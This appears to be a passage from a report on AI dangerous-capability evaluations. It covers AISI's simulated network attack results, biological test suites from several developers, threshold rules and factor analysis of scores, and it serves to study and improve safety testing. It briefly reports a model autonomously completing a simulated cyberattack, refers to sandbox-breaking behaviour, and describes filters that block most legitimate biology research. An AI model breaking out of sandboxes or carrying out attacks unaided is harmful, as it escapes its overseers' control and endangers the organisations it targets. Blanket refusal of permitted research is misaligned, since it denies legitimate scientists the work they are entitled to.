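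In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

The average is useful for tracking progress before any model can complete an attack. If AISI had reported only completed attacks, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 would both have scored zero despite the large difference between them.

Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, and the overall average of 22 doesn't describe a typical attempt. As with ABC-Bench's averages, an agent that always stops partway could have the same average as one that sometimes finishes, but the second is much more dangerous to a company whose attacker can keep trying.

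Steps also differ in difficulty, so counting them can make an agent look closer to finishing an attack than it is. Before Mythos Preview, the best single attempt reached 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent. AISI's researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 percent.

The average also doesn't show why an agent stopped. The records of each attempt can help explain this, and they could also supply the numbers that Murray and colleagues had to ask experts for. If eight of ten attempts reach a step and six of those pass it, the estimated conditional chance of success at that step is 75 percent. This estimate already reflects any skills that the steps share. Estimating the chance for later steps would take many more attempts, because few agents get that far.

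Such figures would still apply only to this network. AISI's simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm. A real company with good monitoring might stop an attack at a step that the agent passes every time in the simulation.

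## How developers combine the two kinds of test

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how strictly to guard it. Biology has no test like AISI's simulated company network, where one agent attempts a whole attack, so developers run smaller tests and form a judgement from all the scores. How much to trust that judgement depends on which combinations of stage and skill the tests cover, and on whether the scores are separate evidence or repeated measurements of one ability.

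### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy that sorts biological tests into four domains. Scientific knowledge covers general facts and concepts. Scientific reasoning covers research skills such as reviewing literature and interpreting graphs. Hazardous biological knowledge covers what someone would need to know for a particular step in creating a biological threat. Automated processes are steps that a model can carry out independently.

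The domains are mostly kinds of skill. The Forum uses attack stages only within hazardous knowledge, where it lists six: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. Amplification means increasing an attack's effect on society without changing its physical impact, for instance through a deception campaign.

This layout makes it easy to forget that automated tests also belong to particular stages. Suppose a developer has knowledge questions for all six stages but only one agent test, on designing DNA. The suite looks complete because the developer has results to report in both domains. If the Forum had divided both domains by stage, five of the twelve boxes would be empty.

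Troubleshooting is also hard to distinguish from other hazardous knowledge, because the Forum includes it there as the tacit knowledge needed to fix a given step. A factual quiz and a test on failed experiments can therefore count as the same kind of evidence. Planning a whole attack has no obvious place, since the reasoning domain concerns research and the hazardous knowledge domain covers individual steps.

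The Forum set out to describe the tests that existed in 2024. It said it would next map specific threats onto the taxonomy and look for gaps.

### Five test suites

OpenAI's August 2025 tests of gpt-oss-120b covered both attack stages and cognitive skills. OpenAI asked the model long-form questions about sensitive information at each of the five stages in its earlier human trial, from ideation to release. Another model, o1-preview, marked the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI compared its marking with that of a biosecurity expert. Four further tests covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.

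On the stage-labelled questions, all the versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, and all the competing models, seemed able to put together relevant information at all five stages. gpt-oss showed a weakness only in the skill tests, where it fell short of the expert thresholds for debugging protocols.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) no longer lists the long-form questions. OpenAI now chooses its tests by asking what would stop a particular kind of attacker. Its "High" threshold concerns novices who want to create known threats. OpenAI believes one of their main obstacles is learning laboratory work, so all four tests for this threshold measure troubleshooting or tacit knowledge. Its "Critical" threshold concerns models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. The four tests for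 this threshold all concern biological design, such as predicting how a small change to a human protein affects its function.

OpenAI thus judges the danger from novices mainly by testing a skill and the danger from experts mainly by testing an attack stage. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave gaps. Poor results on design tests are decent evidence that a model can't yet help an expert invent something new, but much weaker evidence that it can't run an engineering cycle by itself, which also requires planning and execution.

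The multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which has just 60 questions, is the only one of OpenAI's High tests that covers all five stages of the attack pathway. OpenAI is considering retiring it because it may be saturated. If OpenAI retires it without a replacement, none of its High tests will deliberately cover all five stages.

Meta sorts its biological tests for CWM under two headings, "Knowledge (Formal and Tacit)" and "Experimental Design". The knowledge heading includes both WMDP's factual questions and a test of practical troubleshooting in molecular biology. The two headings are hard to separate. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists VCT and the human pathogen test under knowledge in its overview table, but gives their results under experimental design.

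Meta's own tests start from attack stages. For its BioProtocol Proxy, experts wrote 60 protocols for acquiring, producing and scaling up 15 harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. The test has 400 multiple-choice questions about which step comes next, which order is correct or which step is missing. It is one of the few tests in any suite that come close to measuring planning, although it covers the order of steps within a procedure, not the choice of a whole route.

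Shanghai AI Lab selected its tests differently. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adopts the Forum's six stages, then uses a table by Rose and colleagues (2024) showing how much experts expect various AI abilities to help different attackers. The lab chose two abilities from the table. It links expert-level knowledge and reasoning mainly to ideation and design, and troubleshooting mainly to the build stage. According to the table, novices would gain significantly from help with troubleshooting, but they are not among the groups that experts expect to gain considerably from expert-level knowledge.

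An advantage of choosing tests this way is that each has a stated reason for inclusion. However, the laboratory left out autonomous research and the use of biological tools because no standard tests existed, so its choices depended on which tests were available as well as on what mattered. Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assesses five other risks and does not include biology or chemistry.

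Anthropic uses the widest range of methods. One of its system cards lists ten biological evaluations, including long-form virology tasks, a virology test with images, part of LAB-Bench, a test on DNA order screening, computational biology tasks, an uplift trial, and sessions in which experts probe the model. A card from early 2026 also lists an uplift trial for creative biology.

For its strongest models, Anthropic relies heavily on expert judgement. It already treats Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Anthropic also assessed whether the model could replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon, a threshold it had updated the month before in its *Risk Report* (2026). It concluded that the model could not, mostly because it fell short in strategic judgement, original ideas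 and well-calibrated technical advice when people worked with it. Multiple-choice tests measure these skills badly, but the expert panels were small, with only three experts giving feedback on chemical weapons.

For each skill, the table lists the attack stages that each suite covers, or the test's subject where the test has no clear link to a stage.

| Suite | Factual recall | Troubleshooting | Planning | Agentic execution |
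|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Five stages | Five stages, stage scores undisclosed; general laboratory work | Part of the long-form questions; separate score undisclosed | DNA design and ordering, by SecureBio; scores undisclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No separate test by OpenAI | Five stages, stage scores undisclosed; general laboratory work | No separate test by OpenAI | Design; DNA ordering, by SecureBio |
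| Meta, CWM | WMDP's stages, stage scores undisclosed | Acquisition, production and processing, stage scores undisclosed | Order of steps in acquisition and production, stage scores undisclosed | Only short questions with tools |
| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Ideation and design | Build | No separate test | Left out |
| Anthropic, ten-test suite | General biology | Virology | Virology, in long-form tasks | DNA ordering; computational biology |

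Troubleshooting is the best-covered skill, mostly through tests of laboratory work. Most agent tests cover design and DNA ordering, where an agent can do everything on a computer and a program can check the result. Only question sets cover the release stage. There are good safety reasons for this, but such a suite gives a developer little evidence about whether a model that answers those questions correctly could also help someone carry out a release.

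### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Ho and Berg reviewed developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation, in June 2025. Of the eight developers, Anthropic reported the most evaluations. It reported ten for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about such tests. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

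They ranked VCT well above LAB-Bench and WMDP, partly because it tests tacit knowledge that would be useful for creating animal pathogens, whereas LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. VCT also left more room to tell models apart at the time, because the best score on it was o3's 43.8 percent and the other two tests were largely saturated.

The two axes help explain this ranking. VCT tests a more useful skill than WMDP does and covers a more dangerous subject than LAB-Bench's ordinary experiments, so treating a high VCT score as evidence about risk requires fewer assumptions.

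Ho and Berg also criticised how little developers disclosed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for individual tests, and outsiders rarely learned how one company's model performed on another's private tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests.

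Some of this has improved. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each of its own biological tests, and Meta has published scores on its own private tests for open models from OpenAI and Alibaba. xAI, now SpaceXAI, has reported WMDP results. VCT scores have also risen, and SecureBio measured 57.8 percent for Astra, excluding questions the model refused to answer.

Ho and Berg's objection about infrastructure still applies. Making a synthetic virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The tests they reviewed barely covered getting access to one, and newer troubleshooting and design tests don't cover it. They add that many people already have such access, so this gap matters less when assessing a trained insider than when assessing an amateur.

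### Reaching a decision when tests disagree

OpenAI's safety training makes GPT-6 Astra refuse some questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on the model's score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test for the High threshold | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
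| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the threshold, so it treats the model as High "precautionarily". It adds that further laboratory trials might change this conclusion.

The result for tacit knowledge depends on how the model would have answered the questions it refused. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused, or avoided fully answering, another 16. It would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach 80 percent. It got 86 percent of the other 44 right, so it would probably have passed if it had answered every question, unless it tended to refuse the ones it found hardest.

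The ProtocolQA result is harder to explain. Astra fell short of the threshold even with refusals counted as correct, yet it passed TroubleshootingBench, which uses less familiar protocols. Part of the reason may be that the two thresholds come from different groups of experts, one of which may have been better than the other. OpenAI has also changed its description of the ProtocolQA threshold, calling 54 percent the experts' consensus score in 2025 and their 80th percentile in 2026.

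OpenAI decided differently about gpt-oss-120b. The model did well on knowledge and beat the average human score on virology, but fell short on the other three skill tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was not High, even after the company trained a version specifically to do better on biological risks. The reasoning resembles a weakest-link rule, in which strong knowledge can't make up for poor troubleshooting.

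A strict weakest-link rule would also have cleared Astra because of its ProtocolQA result, so OpenAI evidently doesn't apply one. The two decisions fit a majority rule better, but OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative" and doesn't bind itself to any formula. It treated the earlier ChatGPT agent as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also classifies all three models in that family as High, including the cheapest.

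The rule for combining test results can matter more than any single score. Suppose four tests each flag a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and a harmless one 10 percent of the time, with independent errors.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test over the threshold | 99.8% | 34% |
| At least three tests | 82% | 0.4% |
| All four tests | 41% | 0.01% |

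A developer that worries most about missing a dangerous model should act on a single high score and accept that it will sometimes guard a harmless model too strictly. There is a good argument for doing this with a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it later.

The table assumes that the tests make independent errors. If all four always agreed, every rule would flag 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones, and the last three tests would add nothing. OpenAI's four High tests all concern troubleshooting or tacit knowledge, so their errors are probably partly correlated. Three passes out of four are therefore weaker evidence than they would be on independent tests.

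Meta avoided much of this difficulty by comparing CWM with models that people could already download. gpt-oss-120b scored higher than CWM on every biology and chemistry test with scores tabulated in Meta's report. So any rule that treats higher scores as more dangerous would rate CWM as no more dangerous than gpt-oss-120b, however it weights the tests. OpenAI used a similar comparison as a second argument for releasing gpt-oss-120b, pointing out that other open models came close to it on most tests.

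This is a strong argument about the extra risk from one release, but it doesn't show that the existing risk is acceptable. It also becomes easier to make over time. If each developer releases a model slightly better than the last on one test and dismisses the difference as small, the baseline can rise a long way without any single release appearing to matter.

Shanghai AI Lab was more tentative. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and said it would need more detailed threat modelling to draw further conclusions. For cyberattacks, it proposed separate warning levels, each with its own test, for models that help human attackers and models that carry out attacks alone. This is clearer than combining the scores, because a model can pose one danger without the other.

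Developers often adopt safeguards that are much broader than the tests behind them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safety filters on Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, block most biology research tasks and pass the request to a less capable model. A developer can use a filter this broad without knowing which stage or skill is dangerous, but legitimate biologists then have to apply for access to the less restricted version.

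### Do separate scores carry separate information?

Researchers have used factor analysis to study whether tests of language models measure one ability or several. This statistical method looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić applied it to 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance in scores across models.

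In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead found that three factors explained the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did. They identified the three as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which together accounted for a high proportion of the variance.

One factor can account for a large share of the variance in test scores even when an important skill is separate from it. Suppose nine tests all correlate with each other at 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and a tenth correlates with none of them. One factor would still account for 82 percent of the total variance, because it explains so much of the variance in the other nine. But it would not help predict scores on the tenth test, which might measure the skill an attacker lacks.

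The correlation between two tests also depends on which models are compared. Leaderboards include models of very different sizes, and the larger ones do better on almost every test. Suppose general ability accounts for 80 percent of the variance on each of two tests, and the rest is unrelated between them. The two tests then correlate at 0.8. Among models whose general ability has half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.5. Developers mostly need to compare a new model with others near the frontier, where specific strengths account for more of the difference.

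Scores from Shanghai AI Lab show both effects in cybersecurity. The laboratory tested 18 models, three of them in two modes, making 21 entries. Each entry took four sets of knowledge questions and PACEbench, where agents try to break into test computers. Knowledge scores were a good guide to which entries could complete any of the agent tasks. Nine of the ten entries with the highest average knowledge scores completed at least one, compared with one of the other eleven.

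The knowledge average was a poor guide to how much the models could do. Within that top ten, knowledge averages ranged only from 83 to 88 percent, while success on the agent tasks ranged from zero to 41.7 percent. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical scores on two of the four knowledge tests, but Llama completed none of the agent tasks and Gemini completed 26.7 percent. Across all 21 entries, the knowledge average and agent success correlate at about 0.57, so differences in knowledge account for about a third of the variance in agent success. The true relationship may be closer, because eleven entries scored zero and the test couldn't distinguish between them.

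Meta's cyber results suggest that "agentic execution" isn't a single skill either. Of four models, Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on WMDP's cyber questions, at 70.5 percent, and gpt-oss-120b lowest, at 61.4 percent. The order was reversed on Cybench, where gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 challenges and Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. But on another agent test, which gave models detailed guidance and supplied the answer to any step they failed, Llama 4 Maverick completed an average of 54 percent of the steps and gpt-oss-120b 42 percent. The four-challenge gap on Cybench could be chance. Refusals may also explain part of the pattern, because gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a challenge.

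Results from successive models also suggest that no single general ability drives both cybersecurity and biology scores. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach its Critical level in cybersecurity, a clear advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on two biology tests. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 on predicting whether modified virus shells used in gene therapy would assemble, and they scored 65.9 and 66.5 percent on SecureBio's human pathogen test. Astra did much better at reproducing biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83 percent of the original performance compared with Sol's 69, but that task depends heavily on programming.

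Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a way to describe such differences in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, rather than inferring abilities from correlations between whole tests. A language model rated questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and the researchers used the results of 15 models to work out the level of demand each model could handle on each scale. Comparing these levels with a new question's demands predicted a model's success more accurately than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

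This approach does not require anyone to decide in advance whether there is one ability or many. Two models with the same average can have different profiles, and a test meant to measure troubleshooting may mostly demand knowledge. Applying the approach to an attack pathway would mean rating the demands of each step and comparing them with a model's profile. This would connect stages with skills more directly than any of the five suites does. People who know what the steps involve would still have to provide the ratings, and scales designed for written questions can't measure the demands of handling a cell culture.

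On this evidence, treating harmful capability as one general ability is a good first approximation when comparing weak models with strong ones, and a developer can reasonably use a cheap knowledge test to decide which models need closer study. This approximation is a poor basis for deciding whether a leading model has crossed a threshold. A second knowledge test adds little information to that decision, while an agent test or a human trial could change it.
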